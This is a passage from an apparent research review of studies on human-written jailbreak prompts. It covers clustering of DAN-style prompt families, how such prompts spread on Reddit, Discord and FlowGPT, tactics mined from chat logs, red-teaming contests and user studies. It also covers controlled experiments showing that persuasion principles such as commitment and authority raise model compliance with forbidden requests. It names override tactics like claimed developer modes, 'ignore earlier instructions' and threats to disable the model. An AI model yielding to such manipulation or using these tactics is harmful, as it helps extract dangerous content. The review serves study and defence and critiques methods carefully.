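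| Group | Main feature of its prompts | Accounts | Average length in tokens | First and last seen in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A character without rules: the original DAN and close variants | 39 | 426 | 8 January – 11 October |
| Opposite | Two roles, the second contradicting the first | 14 | 454 | 8 January – 20 August |
| Advanced | A claimed developer mode, combined with other strategies | 40 | 934 | 8 February – 15 November |
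| Start Prompt | A distinctive opening that sets the model's behaviour | 35 | 1,122 | 10 February – 20 October |
| Guidelines | New guidelines in place of the developer's | 16 | 496 | 16 February – 6 September |
| Virtualization | A fictional world in which the other strategies are set | 7 | 850 | 28 February – 7 May |
| Fictional | A fictional character or scene | 16 | 647 | 9 March – 29 November |
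| Toxic | A demand for profanity as well as forbidden answers | 39 | 514 | 11 March – 7 December |
| Anarchy | An amoral character | 22 | 328 | 3 April – 9 September |
| Narrative | Answers in the form of a story | 24 | 1,050 | 28 May – 18 December |
| Exception | A claim that the usual rules don't cover this conversation | 32 | 588 | 16 August – 17 December |

Some of the names refer to strategies and others to the tone of the answer or the layout of the prompt. "Toxic", for example, describes the language that users demand in the prompts. The researchers added the names afterwards as summaries, and the algorithm had no information about strategy.

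### One strategy in several groups, several strategies in one

Each group is a family of texts that overlap heavily, most likely because users copied and edited them. The same strategy can appear in several groups, so treating the 11 groups as 11 strategies would count some strategies more than once. Four groups (Basic, Start Prompt, Virtualization and Fictional) use some version of the DAN persona, and "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic terms of each. The representative prompts of three groups (Advanced, Start Prompt and Opposite) ask for two answers, one ordinary and one unrestricted. Privilege escalation appears in both the Advanced group's claimed developer mode and the Exception group's claim that the rules don't apply.

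A group can also mix strategies. Shen and colleagues find at least four in the Advanced group: an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, privilege escalation, deception about what the model can know, and a demand that it always answer. The Toxic group's characteristic terms include the names of several characters, so even the persona varies within that group.

Emotional pressure is again easy to miss, because the researchers' summaries of the Basic and Advanced groups do not mention the threats in the groups' representative prompts. In the Basic prompt, the character loses points for each refusal, and in the Advanced prompt, the model risks being permanently disabled. Each representative is the prompt most closely connected to the others in its group, so threats were probably common in these two groups, which were among the most widely shared of 2023. This evidence is indirect, since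 nobody counted the threats, but it supports the suspicion that the hand-made codebooks recorded many threats simply as role-play.

Prompts in the same group don't have to resemble each other closely. If one user edits prompt A into prompt B, and another edits B into C, the algorithm can group all three even though A and C share little text. The paper's measure of how closely a group is connected equals 1 when every prompt links directly to every other. It is 0.975 for the Virtualization group, where nearly all pairs are more than half alike. It is 0.463 for the Exception group, where prompts are on average about two links apart and many pairs fall below the similarity threshold for a direct link.

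The method can also miss copying. If a user translates a prompt into Spanish, the edit distance between the two versions will be large. When two users write persona prompts independently, the prompts will usually land in separate groups. This is correct when studying copying, but it doesn't help researchers study personas.

Grouping prompts by meaning can fail to separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues also represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, and found that most jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories. Many of those ordinary prompts ask ChatGPT to play a character, so a high share of pretending among jailbreak prompts may partly reflect how people write prompts in general.

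Researchers who label strategies by hand can still use text families to adjust their counts for copied prompts. Shen and colleagues partly did this when they tested prompts on six models. They took five prompts from each main group, regardless of its size: the earliest, the latest, the most central and two at random.

### Who shares the prompts

The researchers traced the jailbreak prompts to 803 user accounts, 79% of which had shared only one. Commenters on these posts often discuss whether the prompt works at all. Twenty-eight accounts were active for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreak prompts each. Together they shared about 250 prompts, which is up to 18% of the collection if no two of these accounts shared the same text. The most active account refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and it adapted prompts for GPT-3.5 to newer models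 such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

A few persistent users may therefore have strongly influenced which strategies became common. If one of them preferred personas, that preference could appear in the data as dozens of persona prompts. There may be fewer people than accounts, since one person can have accounts on both Reddit and Discord.

Large groups also spread further. On average, their prompts appeared on seven sources and came from 24 accounts over 208 days, compared with two sources, two accounts and 42 days for the small groups. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts attract sharers, who then create variants. This is plausible, but group size itself explains part of the difference, because a group of forty prompts has more chances than a group of three to include another account, another website or a later date. If effectiveness drove the spread, the large groups should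 also work much better, but on GPT-3.5 their success rate averaged 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small groups.

### From forums to prompt websites

Jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The first prompt of the Basic group appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and by 9 February variants had reached other forums and Discord servers.

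The Anarchy group spread much more slowly. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, for fear that developers would notice them.

After September 2023, more of the activity moved to websites. The Exception and Narrative groups first appeared after May, and only on FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a service, and increasingly used forums to advertise them.

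An earlier version of the paper, which covered 666 jailbreak prompts up to May 2023, reported a shift from public platforms to private ones, chiefly Discord. With seven more months of data, the later version reported a shift towards public websites instead. Both may have been right for their periods, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that either trend continued in later years.

Jailbreak prompts also tended to grow longer from month to month. They averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as ordinary prompts, and their average length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. The researchers think that users needed more instructions to get past stronger safeguards. But across the 55 prompts tested from the main groups, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

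A change in the mix of prompts could produce the same growth in average prompt length. Prompts in the Narrative group, which began in late May, averaged 1,050 tokens, more than twice the average for the Basic group, which disappeared from the data in October. As elaborate stories replaced short personas, the overall average would have risen even if no user had lengthened a prompt in response to an update.

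### What public collections leave out

A public collection holds only what users chose to post and researchers managed to find. Shen and colleagues picked large communities with special tags or channels for prompts and used the standard format of such posts to extract the text automatically. They would probably have missed a prompt pasted into a private chat or described loosely in a comment. Without access to Discord, they would also have missed the first three months of the Anarchy prompts, when users were trying to keep them secret.

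Users also tend to post prompts that seem to work. If they try two strategies with a thousand prompts each, and 10% of the first set and 2% of the second succeed, they may post 100 prompts of the first kind and 20 of the second. Every posted prompt has then worked at least once, so researchers can't tell from the collection that the first strategy fails nine times in ten. They would see the same counts if both strategies worked equally well and users preferred the first.

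People may post a prompt just because it looks impressive. A single striking answer makes a good screenshot, even if the answer is wrong or the prompt fails on the next ten questions. Long prompts with elaborate characters are also more entertaining to share than a plain rewording of a question, which might work just as well but which few people would consider a jailbreak.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, recovered 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat from February to December 2023. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, so the most popular ones were at the top, where more visitors would see them and could vote for them. Votes therefore reflected a prompt's position on the page as well as whether users thought it worked.

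These votes don't record actual use, so Piet and colleagues used them to simulate which prompts people might have chosen each day. They assumed that novices pick popular prompts and experienced users pick ones that are gaining votes. The simulation turned 76 texts into 3,000 dated examples, which they combined with other prompts to test how quickly jailbreaks change. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This slow decline in detection is consistent with people gradually copying and editing prompts, but the simulation partly builds in that pattern because it repeatedly draws the same 76 texts.

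The choice of model is also skewed. FlowGPT requires users to state which model a prompt is for, and they named GPT-3.5 for about 90% of the jailbreak prompts there and GPT-4 for fewer than 3%. The common strategies in the collection are therefore mostly ones that users tried on a single, easily available model.

### How many were general jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues also relabelled Shen and colleagues' collection by hand because they found the existing labels inadequate for training a detector. They wanted general-purpose jailbreaks, into which a user can insert any forbidden question. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts. They discarded 1,036 single-purpose role-plays, all from FlowGPT and many of them long stories meant to produce sexually explicit content. They sorted the rest and kept about 900.

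Only about a third of the prompts met their definition. The other two-thirds may still have been tagged correctly, since a story that gets a model to write forbidden sexual content is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Piet and colleagues don't explain why they began with 3,219 prompts from a collection that Shen and colleagues say has 1,405. The published data may list a prompt once for every post in which it appeared.

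The result still changes how to read the later groups. Exception and Narrative appear only on FlowGPT, and the representative Exception prompt is an explicit role-play. Their growth in late 2023 may have more to do with demand for sexual role-play than with a new way of getting around refusals. A study that inserts questions about malware or fraud into such prompts tests them for a use their writers never intended. The check of 400 prompts could not reveal this problem, despite its high kappa, because it addressed a different question.

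### Newer collections

Newer collections extend the record past 2023, but none repeats the original study on the same scale. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 items between January and May 2025. Its programs monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub and Twitter/X for posts containing certain keywords, then used a language model to assess whether each post was relevant to chatbot security. On Reddit, they prioritized threads with many comments relative to upvotes.

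These filters favour posts that use familiar vocabulary, so they would miss a jailbreak that nobody discussed in those terms. With 198 items from five months, the collection is also too small to show whether the text families of 2023 had disappeared or continued under new names.

*RTPB2026* (May 2026) is a dataset for testing the security of language models. It combines prompts collected from public repositories and forums with others that its makers wrote or generated. This mix makes it useful for testing a current model on many kinds of attack. A researcher who wanted to use it to study what users were sharing in 2026 would first have to separate the collected prompts from the rest.

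## Conversation logs, contests and interviews

Most attempts to get past a refusal never appear on forums. Chat logs, contests and supervised sessions also include first attempts, failures and plain requests. The people in these sources had different aims, so a strategy that is common in all of them probably isn't popular just because of how users share prompts.

### Tactics mined from chat logs

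Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, looked for jailbreak tactics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public logs of real conversations with users who had not been asked to attack a chatbot. They took the single-turn conversations (one message and one reply) in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either side as harmful. They then gave the users' messages to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew answers an automated classifier labeled harmful.

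The second step was meant to remove plain harmful requests, which even a lightly trained model should refuse, but it probably missed some. A model of the same size, trained on the same data, answered 20.8% of the direct requests in a standard test set. Because of this step, the logs, like the forum collections, contribute only prompts that worked, at least on a weak model.

The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 labelled the full set. It first reduced each prompt to its bare request, then compared that request with the original prompt and listed every tactic that explained the difference, using the list of 35 or defining new ones. For each tactic, it had to quote the relevant words and give a reason.

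GPT-4 often gave the same tactic several names, so the researchers merged tactics whose definitions were close in meaning. They used an encoder to turn each definition into a list of numbers. The usual way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With a threshold of 0.75, the 105,438 labels (about six per prompt) formed 5,688 clusters.

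Eight themes come up most often. Three are forms of pretending: role play, fictional characters and detailed characters. The other five are coded language, recasting the request as another kind of text, denial of ethical limits, rule-breaking and third parties.

### Errors in a model's coding

Six tactics per prompt is three times the average that Liu and colleagues' coders recorded for their website collection. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers instructed GPT-4. They told it that each prompt was a strategic rewrite of a simpler request, and asked it to list the tactics exhaustively without making up irrelevant ones. Under that assumption, almost any feature of a message can count as a tactic, and the list of 35 includes asking politely and asking for a particular writing style.

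The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many labels are spurious. GPT-4 found an average of 1.8 tactics per prompt in a sample of 500 from Safety-Tuned Llamas, a training set that consists mainly of direct requests. If most of those labels are wrong, more than a quarter of the labels on the logs could be wrong. Errors can also carry over from one step to the next, because GPT-4 compared each prompt with a summary of the request that it had written itself.

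Clustering can put different tactics together. One cluster contains both instructing the model "without any subtlety" and obtaining harmful content "in disguise". Another, named after role-play as a rule-breaking entity, contains a threat to the model's existence, which human coders using the early codebooks would also have filed under role-play. None of the 35 original tactics covers threats, pleading or guilt, so GPT-4 had to propose such tactics itself. Those it proposed include one that assigns blame for non-compliance.

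Clustering can also split one strategy into several groups. For example, fictional scenarios, multiple identities and rule-breaking characters form three clusters, although all three involve pretending. The 20 largest clusters cover only a small fraction of the labels. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign of how varied the tactics are, but splitting the clusters too finely would also produce low coverage.

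They also compare the logs with 666 forum prompts from the earlier version of Shen and colleagues' collection, and find 5,688 clusters in the logs and 510 in the forum prompts. The logs had 11 times as many clusters but also supplied 25 times as many prompts, so the difference may be due to sample size. WildChat produced 3,903 clusters and LMSYS-Chat-1M 2,526. If the combined total counts these same clusters, only 741 (13%) appeared in both logs. Many of the rest could reflect one user's habit or GPT-4's choice of words.

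### Two million conversations without strategy labels

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, studied how complex jailbreaks are rather than which strategies they use. They combined six datasets totaling 2,224,629 conversations, including both logs above and records from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

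They identified jailbreaks by toxicity, which automated tools scored from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5. The jailbreak was successful if the model's side also scored above 0.5 (36,288 conversations) and failed if it did not (73,941). They classed all other conversations as normal.

The researchers then compared about 104,000 of these conversations on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a program could compress the text. They summarised each comparison with Cliff's delta:

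delta = P(jailbreak scores higher) − P(ordinary conversation scores higher)

A delta of 0 means that neither kind of text tends to score higher, and ±1 means that one kind always does. The average delta over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where successful jailbreaks had a delta of 0.20 against ordinary conversations. If there were no ties, the jailbreak would be longer in 60% of randomly chosen pairs. This tendency is much weaker than in Shen and colleagues' collection, where jailbreak prompts were on average 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones. People may be more likely to post long, elaborate prompts online than to type them into a chatbot.

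The definition of a jailbreak limits what these results can show. A polite request for help with fraud counts as a normal conversation by this measure, even if a persona prompt gets the model to answer. Someone who pastes in an abusive comment and asks what it means may be recorded as a successful jailbreaker if the model quotes it back. Creo and colleagues disregarded intent because it is hard to measure in large datasets. But if many of their jailbreaks are just rude or sexual messages, it isn't surprising that they are no more complex than other messages.

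They conclude that users are "stuck" below a ceiling of complexity. One of their reasons is that none of the measures follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives have no maximum either, so ruling out a power law doesn't establish a ceiling.

Their result on change over time depends less on the definition. In WildChat, the toxicity of the models' answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, while the toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. The researchers attribute the fall to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without strategy labels, they can't tell which kinds of prompt stopped working.

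### Contests with set tasks

In a contest, the organisers choose the goal, so researchers know what each participant was trying to do. HackAPrompt, a global competition that Schulhoff and colleagues reported on in 2023, collected 600,000 adversarial prompts. Giarrusso and colleagues cite it for two techniques in their taxonomy. The first is presenting a request as a special instruction, and the second is filling a prompt until it approaches the model's input limit. Neither of the early codebooks based on shared prompts has a category for the second technique.

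The Sapienza challenge was much smaller, but people labelled all of its conversations by strategy. Its 48 participants were master's students on a course about AI and robotics. Each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and most wrote in Italian. The nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased statements, give harmful information, invent facts, and reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, with an average of about three adversarial messages each, and 185 of the conversations (13.6%) succeeded.

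The labellers could give a conversation several labels, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| Family | Conversations | Share of all | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal-conflicting attacks | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
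| Data poisoning (of the conversation) | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks (triggers found by earlier research) | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Role play was the technique students most often combined with others, in 331 conversations. In 240 of these, they asked the model to play another AI system. When students used only one technique, they most often gave the request a harmless context, such as academic research. This was also the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks.

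The seven families have similar success rates, and the samples are too small to rank them. Persuasion succeeded in 36 of 250 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 19%, which includes the rates of five of the other six families. The uncertainty is greater than this interval shows because conversations by the same student resemble each other. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%), but with so small a sample the interval runs from about 16% to 53%.

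The tasks also differed in difficulty. Students got past arbitrary restrictions in the model's instructions 48% of the time, several times the overall rate. A family of techniques that they used mostly on this task would look effective even if it didn't help. The 6.4% rate for conversations with no technique isn't a true baseline either, because the students didn't ask the same questions with and without a strategy.

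A family's success rate also reflects everything else in the conversation. If students usually combined persuasion with role play, many successes would count toward both families. The successes in the table add up to 330, although only 185 conversations succeeded, so some conversations were counted in more than one family.

### Testing GPT-5 as a labeller

Giarrusso and colleagues used 91 of the successful conversations to test GPT-5 in two ways. In the first test, GPT-5 read only the user's messages and decided whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attempts that it had missed without it, and missed two that it had caught. If the taxonomy had no effect and the conversations were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

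But all 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, so a detector that called every conversation an attack would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 recognise attacks or just made it more likely to call any conversation an attack. Adding ordinary conversations about the same topics would have distinguished between these explanations.

The second test, in which GPT-5 named the techniques, has a similar weakness. At the most detailed level of the taxonomy, GPT-5 recovered 23% of the human labels when it was given the taxonomy and 17% when it wasn't. These recall figures don't count wrong labels, and GPT-5 may have scored higher with the taxonomy because it named more techniques after reading a long list of them.

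The results are a reason for caution about the tactics from the chat logs. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5 listed only techniques likely to succeed, while GPT-4 listed every one it could find, and an exhaustive list will miss fewer techniques but contain more false labels. Neither paper's figures show how often a human coder would agree with the model's labels on an ordinary user's prompt.

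### Ninety-two people and one question

Yu and colleagues watched people write jailbreak prompts from scratch. Through social media and word of mouth, they recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT. They classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking between 1 and 5 out of 10 as novices, and the half who rated it between 6 and 10 as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

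Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked and stop at any time, but had to start a new conversation for each attempt. Human annotators scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experts began by asking the question directly. All of these requests failed, as did the minor changes that 21 novices tried next. Participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each.

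Yu and colleagues' results show that expertise mattered. Experts were more likely to get answers scored 2 or 3, while some novices got only refusals. Experts also had higher total scores, although a total depends partly on how many times a person tried. In their summary, Yu and colleagues write that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. This can also be true if many novices succeeded once and experts succeeded more often or got more detailed answers. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores.

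Expertise in this study may largely mean familiarity with prompts that were already circulating. Forty-one of the 46 experts (89.1%, though the paper gives 95.3%) imitated existing prompts, often reusing the names of well-known characters. The most common strategies were disguised intent, role play and simulating another AI. Novices came up with similar strategies on their own, and their versions were more varied.

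Some novices also presented the request as a way to protect people, a pattern the researchers hadn't seen in their 448 collected prompts. One claimed to be in danger and pleaded for help, and another claimed to need examples to recognise fake news. Everyone who tried this pattern got at least one detailed answer. But the first message applies emotional pressure and the second gives a calm, practical reason, so their shared success doesn't show that the emotion helped.

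The study used a single question, about misinformation, and a single model. In the researchers' own tests, misinformation was among the topics on which collected prompts most often drew detailed answers, so a question about malware or hate speech might have produced a different mix of strategies. Participants rated their own expertise, and nine in ten were 35 or younger.

### What people say about their attempts

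Researchers can't learn from logs or timed sessions why people jailbreak models on their own initiative. A participant who receives a gift card for an hour of jailbreaking has a different reason from someone who spends 250 days refining prompts on Discord. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie and colleagues interviewed practitioners about their strategies and motives. Interviews can't show how common a strategy is, because people describe what they remember and find worth telling.

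After the sessions, Yu and colleagues asked participants for their thoughts in their own words. Thirty-three of the 92 said they were astonished that people could manipulate a seemingly secure model in this way, and 53 said stronger protections were urgently needed. Those who volunteered an opinion may have felt more strongly than the rest.

### How common each strategy is in each source

The sources use different codebooks, so the shares in this table are only roughly comparable.

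| Source | What people were doing | Pretending | Emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' collection | Sharing finished prompts on one website | 97% of prompts | No category |
| Yu and colleagues' collection | Sharing finished prompts on several sites | 80% (role play or simulated AI) | No category |
| Jiang and colleagues' logs | Using a chatbot for their own purposes | Three of the eight commonest themes | Blame and threats appear, without a share |
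| Sapienza challenge | Attacking one model on set tasks | 51% of conversations | Part of the 18% labelled persuasion |
| Yu and colleagues' user study | Trying to get one forbidden answer | Among the experts' main strategies | Pleading by novices, without a share |

Pretending ranks at or near the top everywhere, but it is less dominant among the students than on the prompt-sharing sites. The gap would be wider if the definitions matched, because the Sapienza family includes harmless research contexts, which Yu and colleagues put in a separate category. Effort may be one reason for the gap. A 300-word persona prompt is easy to copy but tedious to write, so a student with two hours and a hidden word to extract may try something shorter first. The task also matters, since a character without morals is of little use for making a model invent facts.

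In the challenge, goal-conflicting attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or never to refuse, were almost as common as pretending. Many forum prompts contain such instructions inside a persona, so the sources may differ mostly in how their prompts were labeled.

Emotional pressure is easier to find in these studies than in the forum collections, but it may not be more common, because nobody counted it in the forum prompts. The 18% for persuasion is an upper limit on emotional pressure, since it also includes appeals to logic and authority and plain repetition. Judging from a handful of examples, the form of the pressure also seems to differ. The widely shared forum prompts threaten the model or its character, whereas a novice in the user study pleaded on their own behalf. One reason pleas are rarer on prompt-sharing sites could be that a personal emergency has to fit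 the question, which makes it harder to reuse in a template than a threat to a character.

### Conversations with more than one message

The early codebooks treat a jailbreak as a single text, but some strategies in the Sapienza challenge were visible only across several messages. A student might begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards the forbidden one, and a coder who labelled each message separately would usually have missed the strategy. Used alone, this gradual approach succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations.

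The user study required a new conversation for each attempt, which would have kept this strategy out of its results even if it worked well. A participant suggested it in the survey afterwards, and when Yu and colleagues tried it briefly, the model began refusing halfway through. The two results don't contradict each other, because Minerva-7B is a much smaller model than GPT-3.5 and the tasks were different. Jiang and colleagues also excluded the strategy, by taking only single-turn conversations from the logs.

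Labelling whole conversations creates a different problem, because the labels don't record the order in which strategies were tried. Suppose students try role play first and plead only if the model refuses. If role play works, the conversation gets one label and counts as a success for role play. If the model refuses both times, the conversation counts as a failure for both strategies. Pleading is tested only where role play has failed, so its success rate will look worse than it would if students tried it first.

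The Sapienza figures also count branches of conversations, so if a student returned to an earlier point and tried a different ending, the opening strategy would be counted twice.

To compare strategies fairly, coders would have to label every message, note where the model refused, and separately label patterns that span the conversation. They would still have to guess what the user intended at each step. The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset reduces this guesswork because, according to Giarrusso and colleagues, its labels draw on notes in which the attackers described their reasoning and strategy.

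## Controlled experiments on persuasion and emotional pressure

Someone on Reddit used a prompt now known as the "grandma exploit" to get a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) classes it as an emotional appeal. But the prompt also has the model play the user's grandmother, so either the emotion or the role-play could explain its success. Most collected prompts are ambiguous in the same way. To tell which element works, researchers have to write their own prompts and change one thing at a time.

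### How an experiment isolates a technique

Social psychologists have described persuasion techniques that people use to gain compliance, such as appeals to authority. To test one on a model, researchers write two prompts that make the same request. The treatment prompt uses the technique, and the control prompt uses neutral wording of about the same length and tone. They send each prompt many times and measure the technique's effect as the difference between the two success rates.

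Researchers also randomly assign each conversation to one of the two prompts. In studies of people, this balances differences between participants. A model starts each conversation fresh, so random assignment mainly protects against changes during the experiment, such as an unannounced update to the model.

Running the same two prompts many times gives a precise estimate of the difference between them. If the control prompt succeeds in 85.4% of 1,000 conversations and the treatment prompt in 92.3% of another 1,000, the effect is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 10. But that interval applies only to those two prompts. The same technique might have a different effect if worded differently, so even thousands of conversations with one pair of prompts test only one example of the technique.

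### Seven principles on GPT-4o mini

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Each principle had a treatment and a control prompt for each request, and the researchers ran 1,000 conversations per prompt, or 28,000 in all. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each answer complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

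Average compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the treatment prompts.

| Principle | What the treatment relies on | Insult: control → treatment | Drug: control → treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's endorsement | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment | A milder request that the model has already granted | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
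| Reciprocity | A large favour to the model | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
| Social proof | A claim that compliance is common | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |

Compliance increased significantly in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was liking on the drug question, where the control had already reached 99.9%.

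The average control rate of 33.3% depends heavily on how the researchers worded their controls, so it is not a baseline rate. The control for commitment was the bare question, which gives a baseline of 0.7% for the drug question. The other controls added supposedly neutral text, and compliance with them ranged from 1.0% to 99.9%. One piece of text that didn't praise the model therefore raised compliance by 99 points, about as much as the strongest principle did.

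Most treatments can still be compared with their own controls, but the effect of commitment is harder to isolate. Its treatment includes an earlier exchange in which the model answers a similar, harmless question, while its control has none. An earlier conversation about something unrelated might also have raised compliance. Excluding commitment lowers the average effect from 39 points to 30.

The requests were also mild. A user who asks for an insult has agreed to it, and lidocaine is a common medicine. When Meincke and colleagues tested three more insults and two more drugs in 70,000 conversations, the average effect was 28 points. Commitment was again the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied by request.

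A pilot on the larger GPT-4o found a much smaller effect. Of 49 combinations of persuasion principle and request, 12 had control prompts that the model always complied with, and 10 never got compliance with or without persuasion. In the other 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%. Leaving out the 12 is reasonable, since their rates couldn't rise. But the rates in the 10 could have risen and didn't, and including them lowers the average effect from about 10 percentage points to about 8.

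### The replication on reasoning models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three models that reason before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models how to synthesize six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% when prompts used a persuasion principle. It increased for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

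Commitment had the largest effect (47% to 83%), followed by unity (23% to 45%) and social proof (57% to 76%). Authority (25% to 35%) and scarcity (54% to 63%) had smaller effects, and liking (19% to 26%) and reciprocity (24% to 31%) had the smallest. The researchers warn against treating this order as a general ranking, because the effects varied with the wording. The commitment control was again a bare question. Excluding commitment, the average effect is about 12 percentage points.

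After a pilot, the researchers kept only substances for which the models neither always refused nor always answered. Persuasion can make the most difference on such borderline requests, so the 16 points may not apply to requests that a model refuses almost every time. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the rates also include partial compliance. An answer counted as partial if it gave some of the chemistry but left out details such as quantities.

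The effect was less than half as large as in 2025. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models and to the first study's easier request for an insult. But the drug question alone had shown a 38-point effect in 2025, so the insult request can't account for the drop. The new substances, prompts and scoring might account for some of it.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls steeply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. The team therefore had to find less obvious versions of some principles. The 16-point figure comes from prompts that skilled researchers had adapted to these models, and an ordinary user's flattery or deadline might have no effect or lower compliance.

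In the published examples for four of the seven principles, both the treatment and the control cast the model as a student, so these comparisons measure what persuasion adds to a prompt that already uses pretending. The most widely quoted result comes from one of these comparisons. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% when it came from a sister. This result comes from a single pair of prompts on one model and one substance, and its 60-point effect is far above the 22-point average for unity.

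### Forty techniques on the models of 2023

Zeng and colleagues tested a much wider range of techniques. They listed 40 from research in psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and language processing. They say they grouped these into 13 strategies, although their published list has 15 headings. The techniques include logical appeals, endorsements, compliments, time pressure, threats and false promises.

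A language model then reworded 42 forbidden requests on 14 topics, writing 20 versions of each request with each technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their plain form. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% on some topics, while threats were generally weaker. The best technique depended on the topic. Logical appeal worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, and negative emotional appeals showed the opposite pattern.

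The paper is better known for a success rate of over 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A request counted as a success if at least one prompt worked in up to ten trials. Each trial used all 40 techniques, so each of the 50 requests had up to 400 chances. After three trials, or 120 prompts, the rates were 68% on Llama 2, 86% on GPT-3.5, 88% on GPT-4, and 0% on two early Claude models. If the prompts were independent and equally good, a success rate of less than 2% per prompt would be enough to reach 88% in 120 attempts.

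Repetition also makes plain requests more likely to succeed. Llama 2 answered half of Nguyen and colleagues' unaltered requests within a hundred attempts each. The requests and judges differ, but the comparison suggests that persuasion contributed much less than 68 points on that model.

The experiment also lacked matched controls. The persuasive prompts were longer than the plain requests, and the rewording could soften what they asked for. One published example, a negative emotional appeal about explosives, asks only for a high-level description of the chemistry. A model might answer that even without the emotional appeal.

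These rates are now historical, because every model in the study dates from 2023 or earlier. Zeng and colleagues suspected that more capable models might be easier to persuade, since GPT-4 complied after fewer trials than GPT-3.5. The later experiments suggest the opposite. Persuasion affected GPT-4o and the reasoning models of 2026 less than GPT-4o mini. The zero rates for Claude haven't held generally either, although the researchers who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 deliberately chose borderline requests.

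### Emotional pressure on its own

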